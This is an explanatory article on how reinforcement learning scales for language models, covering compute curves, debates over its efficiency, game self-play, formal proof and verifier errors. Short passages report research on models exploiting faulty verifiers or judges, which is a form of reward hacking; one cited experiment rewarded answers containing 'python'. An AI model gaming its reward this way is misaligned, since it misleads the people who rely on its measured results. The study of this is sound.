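The experiments used a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the team recorded the average success rate. Extra compute meant more passes over the same training problems. After an early stretch of rapid improvement, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

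R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

For the largest run, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. Suppose the model starts at 29.5%, so that it has 35 points to gain:

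| GPU-hours | Multiple of midpoint | Success rate | Gain from last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,727 | ¼ | 32.5% | – |
| 5,455 | ½ | 37.7% | 5.2 |
| 10,909 | 1 | 47.0% | 9.3 |
| 21,818 | 2 | 56.3% | 9.3 |
| 43,636 | 4 | 61.5% | 5.2 |
| 87,272 | 8 | 63.5% | 2.0 |

Doubling the GPU-hours to reach the midpoint adds 9.3 points. Doubling them again adds another 9.3 points but takes twice as many additional GPU-hours. One more doubling after the last row would add only 0.7 points. According to the fitted curve, the model would still fail more than a third of its attempts on these problems, however long the same training continued.

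Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The estimated ceiling can depend on the type of curve, however. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% on the same data and 74% when they left out the first 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points, so they treat differences below 2 points as noise.

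### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Some changes to the training moved the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. These are some of the fitted values:

| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer outputs (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
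| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The larger model overtook the 8B model using a sixth of the 8B model's reinforcement-learning compute. Longer outputs and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. If both runs start from 29.5%, the fitted curves put the standard run ahead of the long-output run by 59% to 45% at 10,000 GPU-hours, with the long-output run ahead by 64% to 61% at 100,000. A team that compared the two setups only in short experiments would choose the worse one for a long run.

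Using higher-precision 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. One program generates the attempts and another updates the model, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors disrupt it. In the finished recipe, the change made little difference to the 8B model because other changes had already made training more stable, but it still helped the larger model. A low ceiling can therefore come from a fault in the training rather than a limit of the model.

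The methods for normalizing advantages and averaging the loss over tokens mostly affected how fast the model improved. Khatri and colleagues say the same of their curriculum, which dropped problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time, although their own test of it also showed a higher ceiling.

Changing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total number of attempts held fixed, made no clear difference. This is expected, because regrouping the same attempts doesn't produce more rare successes. But the fitted ceilings in that comparison still ranged from 58.5% to 61.0%. That 2.5-point spread is not much smaller than the 3.5-point gain from longer outputs or larger batches, so the fitted ceilings alone would be weak evidence that those two changes help. But both changes also improved results on AIME 2024.

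### Whether longer training finds new strategies

These curves measure average success on a single attempt, so a higher ceiling does not necessarily mean wider reach. The evidence that long training also widens reach comes largely from ProRL, Nvidia's 1.5B model. According to Khatri and colleagues, training it for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks uncovered "novel solution strategies beyond a model's base capabilities". Its developers kept the run stable by penalizing drift, periodically resetting the policy and controlling entropy. If long training does widen reach, many studies that found no gain in reach stopped too early.

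The grammar experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues supports the idea that training duration matters, since the model's shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations. Tests of ProRL are less favourable. The model became able to solve new problems in three kinds of logic puzzle, but in the broader comparison by Wu and colleagues it lost the ability to solve about four times as many problems as it learned to solve. Long training seems able to produce new strategies on some tasks while making the model lose solutions on others. The 100,000-hour run used six times as much compute as ProRL and would be a much better test, but pass@k would have to be measured at large k before and after training.

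### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute compared with letting a model think for longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis appears to span a factor of about 100.

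Over that range, more inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer) raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about half as much for each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases. By this estimate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement-learning compute.

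A later chart for o3, o1's successor, gives some support, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold across the two models. But 10,000 is a round figure. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more compute, or about 7,400 times more at the rate in the o3 chart.

Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning despite such poor returns because they started with very little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. If it already uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for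 pretraining. Ord expected other companies to get perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. By Ord's rough estimate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning also comes from longer answers, according to Ord. Training a base model into a reasoning model improved results somewhat at a fixed answer length, but much more by enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every use, whereas training is a one-time cost for the developer.

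### How much a pass or fail can teach

In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord gives a reason to expect poor returns. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than a token provides late in pretraining. For an agent's task that takes a million tokens, the amount per token is a hundred times smaller.

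One bit is the maximum, which an attempt provides only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average is:

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a pass/fail reward provides at most about 0.08 bits of information per attempt. Ord acknowledges that such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measures of what it does learn. Rewards that give partial credit can provide more than one bit, and learning whether a solution worked may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a discussion-board comment.

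The limit also matters less for reliability than for new knowledge. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least 6.6 bits, and a hundred attempts at the 1% rate provide up to about 8 bits. Pass-or-fail rewards can therefore supply enough information to make a rare success common. Teaching a model a large body of facts this way would take an enormous number of attempts. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, predicting that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the areas companies train on and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

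### Epoch AI's reply

The research group Epoch AI agrees that, on tasks a model can already solve, more inference often improves results more cheaply than more reinforcement learning. But in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI objects that the factor of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though their experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

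The amount of training compute needed to match a given increase in inference is very sensitive to the slope of Ord's training line. If better methods doubled that slope, matching 100 times more inference would take about 100 times more training compute instead of 10,000 times more. But a steeper curve can still level off, and Khatri and colleagues' curves level off well within the range of their experiments.

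Epoch AI's other objection is that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that part of this trend may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. Falling prices make it cheaper to use the long answers that reinforcement learning enables, but they don't make an extra hour of that training more productive.

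### Gains at the same pretraining loss

In late 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Anthropic responded with its own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). These figures help separate pretraining from what comes after it because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. When two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come mostly from later training or from how the models use inference.

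A Chinese technology outlet's report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these losses alongside scores on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
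| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

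These numbers are strong evidence that training after pretraining can greatly raise a frontier model's scores. They don't isolate the effect of reinforcement-learning compute, because o1 and o3 also write much longer answers than GPT-4o. o3 had more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher, but other changes may have contributed. An index of benchmark scores also can't show whether a model has learned to solve problems it never could before or solves the same problems more reliably.

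### Algorithmic progress

Compute is only one way to improve training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes recent growth in capability mainly to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

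Ord put the pretraining of the models behind o1 and o3 at about 10²⁵ operations. By that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much compute for all their training, an increase far smaller than those Ord considered unaffordable. This fits Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, but it weakens the conclusion that progress from training was nearly over.

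Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If reinforcement learning became more efficient at that rate, the gains would match a tenfold increase in compute after about 15 months and a 10,000-fold increase after about five years. The estimate covers training as a whole, so the rate for reinforcement learning alone could be higher or lower. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

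Ord's argument also assumed that pretraining had stalled. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's losses as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. If the improvement is real, reinforcement learning now starts from better base models, so recent gains in capability are weaker evidence of what extra reinforcement learning achieves by itself.

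Kaplan evidently expects more reinforcement learning to keep improving models. One of Kaplan's objections to a limit on pretraining is that companies would respond by training smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. That would be a poor strategy if more reinforcement learning brought little further improvement.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up each company's progress only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist thinks reinforcement learning may explain both changes, though many people credit the second to AI agents that help with research. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, had already gained 7.6 index points over its predecessor at the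 same pretraining loss in February 2025, months before Anthropic's progress sped up. Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning only on a small scale for that model, but nostalgebraist's explanation would then require a much larger increase later that year.

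## Why game self-play surpassed its starting policy

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could do at the start. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, began with random moves and trained only on games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. According to Yue and colleagues, successes like this one led to the belief that RLVR would teach language models new kinds of reasoning. But game programs had several advantages that ordinary RLVR lacks.

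### From random moves to superhuman play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program built around a single neural network. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its parameters start out random, and training then repeats a loop:

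1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play to a new position and records the network's value for it.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the actual results.
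5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

This method of looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, or zero if the search hasn't tried it. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried. As n grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q.

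Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%, but A leads to positions worth 0.3 and B to positions worth 0.6. With c = 1, the search first tries B after about two dozen simulations, yet about 93% of the 1,600 simulations go to B. Training then raises the probability the network gives B.

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared this version with earlier programs using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games:

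| Program | Training began with | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | random play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | random play | 3,055 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan with search. Training had therefore built a lot of skill into the network itself, as RLVR builds some of the benefit of best-of-n into a language model. But search during play still added 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, which is only a rough guide for gaps this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

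AlphaGo Master is the closer parallel to a language model because it started by imitating people. It used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, along with some handcrafted features, and far surpassed the human players it had imitated. Starting from human data therefore doesn't by itself limit a system to human ability, though it may have held Master back somewhat, since AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

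*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the self-play games. In chess, it overtook the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

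### Search that improves every move

AlphaGo Zero's first run and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from similar numbers of complete attempts, 4.9 million games and 5.3 million answers, but AlphaGo Zero got far more information from each one. If games averaged 200 moves, its games contained about a billion moves, and a separate search supplied a better target for nearly every move. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got only one mark, right or wrong, for each answer.

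The search targets are useful even in a lost game. If the network ranked A highest on move 40 and the search ranked B highest, training moves the network towards B regardless of who won. GRPO provides no such correction when every answer in a group fails.

RLVR has a limited form of search because it compares several attempts at each problem, but it compares only finished answers. If the model starts well and then makes an arithmetic error, ordinary RLVR doesn't return to the point before the error and try again.

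Adding a search like AlphaGo Zero's to a language model, with 1,600 simulations per token, would multiply the computation needed to generate an answer by about 1,600. Searching over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens doesn't reduce this factor if each simulation has to write a step. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and gave it up. It reported that text has far more possible continuations than a game such as chess, and that it was hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search.

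### An opponent of equal strength

Self-play in Go can start from random moves because one side wins every game, however badly both play. The program only has to play slightly better than a similarly weak opponent, rather than find a good game by chance, and training can reinforce those small differences.

A mathematics problem, by contrast, sets a fixed standard. A model that chooses tokens at random will practically never meet it and so would get no reward to learn from, which is why RLVR needs pretraining to supply its first successes. The number of possible moves is not the main difference, since random play in Go, with 362 options per turn, would produce any particular 200-move game only about once in 10⁵¹² attempts. AlphaGo Zero could still start from random play because it did not have to produce a particular game to get a reward.

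By the same arithmetic, AlphaGo Zero's training fits the definition of sharpening, because it only raised the probability of moves its random starting network could already have played. But nobody could have sampled a champion's game from that network. Training reached that level through repetition, with each improved network producing better games for the next one to learn from.

Self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically. When a player wins half its games, 99.997% of groups of 16 games contain both wins and losses. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures when a language model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. RLVR's problems don't get harder as the model improves, so a growing share of training can go to problems the model has nearly mastered.

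Some developers try to replace the missing opponent by having a model write its own problems. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model writes tasks about short computer programs and tries to solve them, and running the programs gives the correct answers. The model gets no reward for writing a task that it always or never solves, which keeps the difficulty in a useful range without problems from an outside source.

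But a success rate near one half is a weaker guarantee for self-written problems than for games. In Go, a player can keep beating stronger opponents only by playing better. A problem writer can make tasks harder by making them longer or more tedious, without requiring any new idea. The solver also practices only on the kinds of problem the writer can produce, and that practice may not carry over to the problems people care about. To show that the method lets a model solve problems its base model can't, researchers would need to compare the two models' pass@k at large k on problems the model did not write.

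The evidence for matching difficulty to ability, such as Zhang and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic problems, is better than the evidence for self-play itself.

### Trying moves the network dislikes

Search can miss a good move if the network gives it too little probability. In the earlier example, if the network gave B only 0.1%, the search would need about 90,000 simulations before trying it once, so with 1,600 it would never find that B was better. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, with the noise making up a quarter of the total. If the noise raises B to 5%, the search tries it after about 70 simulations.

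Language models also give every token some probability, but nothing in ordinary RLVR makes the model try a promising but very unlikely step. Adding the same kind of noise to a language model's output would do more harm than in Go. A poor simulated move wastes a little computation, and the search can reject it before the program plays. Without search, a random token stays in the answer, and the model has to continue from it. Lee and colleagues' hints are a better substitute because they steer the model towards an unusual method while still letting it write sensible text.

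### Judging unfinished work

AlphaGo Zero's value estimates let it evaluate a line of play without finishing the game. GRPO has no such estimates and only compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Some RLVR methods do train a value network, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), but PPO left about as large a sampling efficiency gap as the other five algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared. PPO uses its value estimates after the model has finished an answer, to set how strongly to reinforce each token, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses them to choose what to try next, which is probably the more important use.

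A value network is also harder to train on difficult problems. In self-play, wins and losses are about equally common, so the network gets plenty of examples of both. If a language model fails nearly every attempt at a problem, the best estimate for almost any partial answer is close to zero, so the network's estimates don't distinguish promising starts from hopeless ones.

The other part of AlphaGo Zero's evaluation comes from the exact rules of Go, which determine which moves are legal, what position follows from each and who has won at the end. If its value network overrates a position, training on the results of later games corrects the error. RLVR can apply exact rules to the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not to the reasoning. A developer could train another model to judge each step, but the first model might learn to exploit that judge's errors.

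### Formal proof as a game with exact rules

Formal proof supplies the missing rules. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof begins with a statement to prove, and each step either transforms what remains to be proved or produces an error. When nothing remains, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof, so lucky guesses and errors that cancel out no longer count as successes.

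With a formal checker, developers also don't need to know the correct answer in advance, as they do when they reward a model for solving an ordinary mathematics problem. Lean can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, so a system can keep learning on problems whose answers its developers don't know. Lean's library of formal mathematics also provides training material. According to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, AI researchers needed such a library to train systems like AlphaProof. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by combining a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm.

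Checking each step makes long proofs much easier to find. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately and lets the model retry it, the model needs only about 1,111 attempts at individual steps. A system can therefore prove theorems that it would almost never prove by sampling whole proofs, even if training has only made its individual steps more reliable.

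This calculation assumes that the model can already identify which steps to prove. Lean accepts a true but useless statement as readily as a crucial one, so it provides the equivalent of a game's rules but no way to tell which positions are winning. Formal proof also has no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty. If a theorem is too hard, every attempt fails, just as in ordinary RLVR.

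### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean's users certified that it was correct and proved the right statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

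Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have recalled the proof from its pretraining data. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes other AI results from a six-month period, including the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 700 results that OpenAI released at once in October. The flat pass@k curves of small models therefore don't show the limits of a complete AI system.

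A complete system includes much more than reinforcement learning, however. In an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in August 2026, Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but its search found a new result about how many of the zeros obey it. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. A test that allowed only one idea would have missed the result. The magazine also reports that Claude used 60 other copies of itself to vet its approaches. According to Anthropic, these copies reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch.

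The November proof had more human help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, likewise credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Alpöge himself gives Claude more of the credit, in an account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude proposed one of the most surprising steps, an extremely long chain of a known construction.

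The August and November attempts differed in more than the amount of human guidance, so the success of the one with more guidance doesn't show that guidance caused it. Three months passed between them, Anthropic may have used a stronger model for the second, and new mathematics had appeared in the meantime. The timeline that Mowshowitz summarizes starts with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the full proof on November 16.

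The proof seems to combine known methods in a new way. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an existing argument by the mathematician Stepanov, and Rubinstein has compiled a list of published results that the Lean proof uses. This resembles the skill composition that reinforcement learning produced in small puzzles, but on a much larger scale. The resemblance doesn't show where Claude learned to combine methods this way. Pretraining could have supplied the methods and some ability to connect them, reinforcement learning could have made long chains of reasoning reliable, and search could have found the combination that worked.

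No published account seems to separate these contributions. A test would have to give Claude's base model the same tools, number of attempts and guidance as the trained model. The guidance could not be repeated for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge now knows how the proof goes. Problems that AI systems can work on with little human help would make a fairer test, but only Anthropic could run it on Claude.

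## Why each further nine is harder to train

On problems a model usually fails, training runs short of successes to reinforce. On problems it usually solves, training runs short of failures to correct. At 99.9% success, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts are mixed:

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a failure | Rollouts per failure | Best-of-n attempts to get there from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 10 | 1 |
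| 99% | 14.9% | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | 10,000 | 4 |

A model with success rate p fails on average once every 1/(1 − p) rollouts, so each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million attempts, would contain 530,000 failures if every problem had a 90% success rate, but only 5,300 at 99.9%.

With best-of-n, each further nine of reliability takes a fixed number of extra attempts, which is one for a model that starts at 90%. Training is harder because it requires finding out how the model fails and changing that behavior, while best-of-n only requires detecting a failure and trying again.

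GRPO makes up for part of the shortage by giving a lone failure among 16 rollouts a large advantage, −3.87. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how quickly errors disappear under this rule. They follow one problem on which the model answers wrongly with probability e. With a perfect verifier and learning rate η, the error rate changes at:

rate of change of e = −η [e(1 − e)]^(3/2)

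Late in training, the error rate e is roughly 4/(η²t²), where t is the number of training steps. Cutting it tenfold therefore takes √10, or about 3.2, times as many steps in total. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as failures become rarer, so each remaining failure is weighted more heavily. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, these false rejections keep the standard deviation from shrinking. The error rate then falls only in proportion to 1/t, and each further nine takes ten times as many steps in total.

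The faster rate also depends on groups being large enough to contain failures. Once the success rate passes 96%, more than half of groups of 16 contain no failures. When a group rarely contains more than one, the expected change in the failure rate e per step is proportional to e², so each further nine again takes ten times as many steps as the last, even with a perfect verifier.

### Dropping mastered problems

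Developers often respond by dropping problems the model has nearly mastered from training. Khatri and colleagues' recommended recipe permanently removes problems once the model's success rate on them reaches 90%, on the grounds that problems that become easy usually stay easy. Removing them raised the performance ceiling in a direct comparison, but putting them back into the finished recipe left the ceiling about the same.

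The ceiling is an average success rate, and dropping mastered problems from training suits that measure. Raising a problem's success rate from 50% to 90% adds 40 points. Raising it from 90% to 99.9% adds only 9.9 points and takes far more rollouts. Dropping mastered problems therefore directs compute to those the model still often fails, and leaves the mastered ones at about one nine, or 90%.

Some problems may be removed from training before their true success rate reaches the threshold. If removal depended on a single group of 16 attempts, it would require at least 15 successes, and a problem the model solves 80% of the time would have a 14% chance of being removed. Because removal is permanent, later training would not correct the mistake.

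More ordinary training might not have helped much anyway. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, sampled 128 answers from a 1.5B reasoning model on each of 7,500 MATH training problems. They ran ordinary RLVR on the 2,147 problems the model had answered correctly 121 to 127 times. Its average accuracy on five other benchmarks went from 40.6% to 40.7%. That average doesn't measure whether the model became more reliable on the problems it trained on.

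### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose a verifier rejects a share b of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones. The success rate it reports is:

measured rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If it rejects 1% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, the results are:

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of reported failures that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% | 92% |
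| 99% | 98.0% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 1% |

Suppose a grader rejects every wrong answer but also 1% of correct ones. The measured success rate then can't exceed 99%, however good the model becomes. At a true rate of 99.9%, about ten of every eleven answers that training penalizes are correct. With 16 answers per group, about 16% of groups appear to contain a failure, instead of 1.6%, but most of those groups contain no real mistake for the model to learn from.

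Accepting 1% of wrong answers hardly changes the measurement. A model with a true rate of 99% scores 99.01%. The harm comes from training, if the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. Those answers then earn the same reward as right ones, so training has no reason to remove them. Removing only the answers the verifier rejects, and keeping the rest in their original proportions, leaves a true success rate of:

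p / (p + a(1 − p))

With a = 1%, a model that starts at 90% ends at 99.9%, one that starts at 30% ends at 97.7%, and one that starts at 1% ends at only 50%. All three would score 100% on the verifier. Random verifier mistakes do less harm, because wrong answers still earn less than right ones on average. Rad and colleagues show that in their model, accuracy still approaches 100% as long as such a verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

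Real verifiers often have error rates far above 1%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average, usually because of notation or formatting, but at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. A language model used as a judge on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

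Verifier errors also make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not include. The flawed problems amount to about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could not reach one nine.

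Tests that are too lenient can inflate a model's score without doing much damage to the model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5B coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One version had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other a different set of about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests accepted and the larger set rejected. About 48% were wrong, and the rest reflected faults in the tests. The wrong programs did not become more common during 400 steps of training, so the model seems to have kept making its existing mistakes rather than learning to exploit the tests.

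Verifier errors that a model learns to exploit do much more harm than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training with it, the model's true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. In another study, randomly reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a 7B model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

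That tolerance for random errors may not extend to high reliability. At 76% success, real failures are common enough to outnumber correct answers marked wrong, even if the grader makes a fair number of those mistakes. At 99.9% success, a grader that rejects 1% of correct answers produces about ten false failures for every real one. None of these experiments trained a model to anywhere near that level.

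False rejections are easier to fix than false acceptances. In the 99.9% example, the verifier rejects only 1.1% of answers, so a developer can recheck each one carefully. One method in the survey uses a small model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Finding false acceptances would mean rechecking the other 98.9% of answers. False acceptances may also become harder to catch as models improve. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

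### Reliability on new problems

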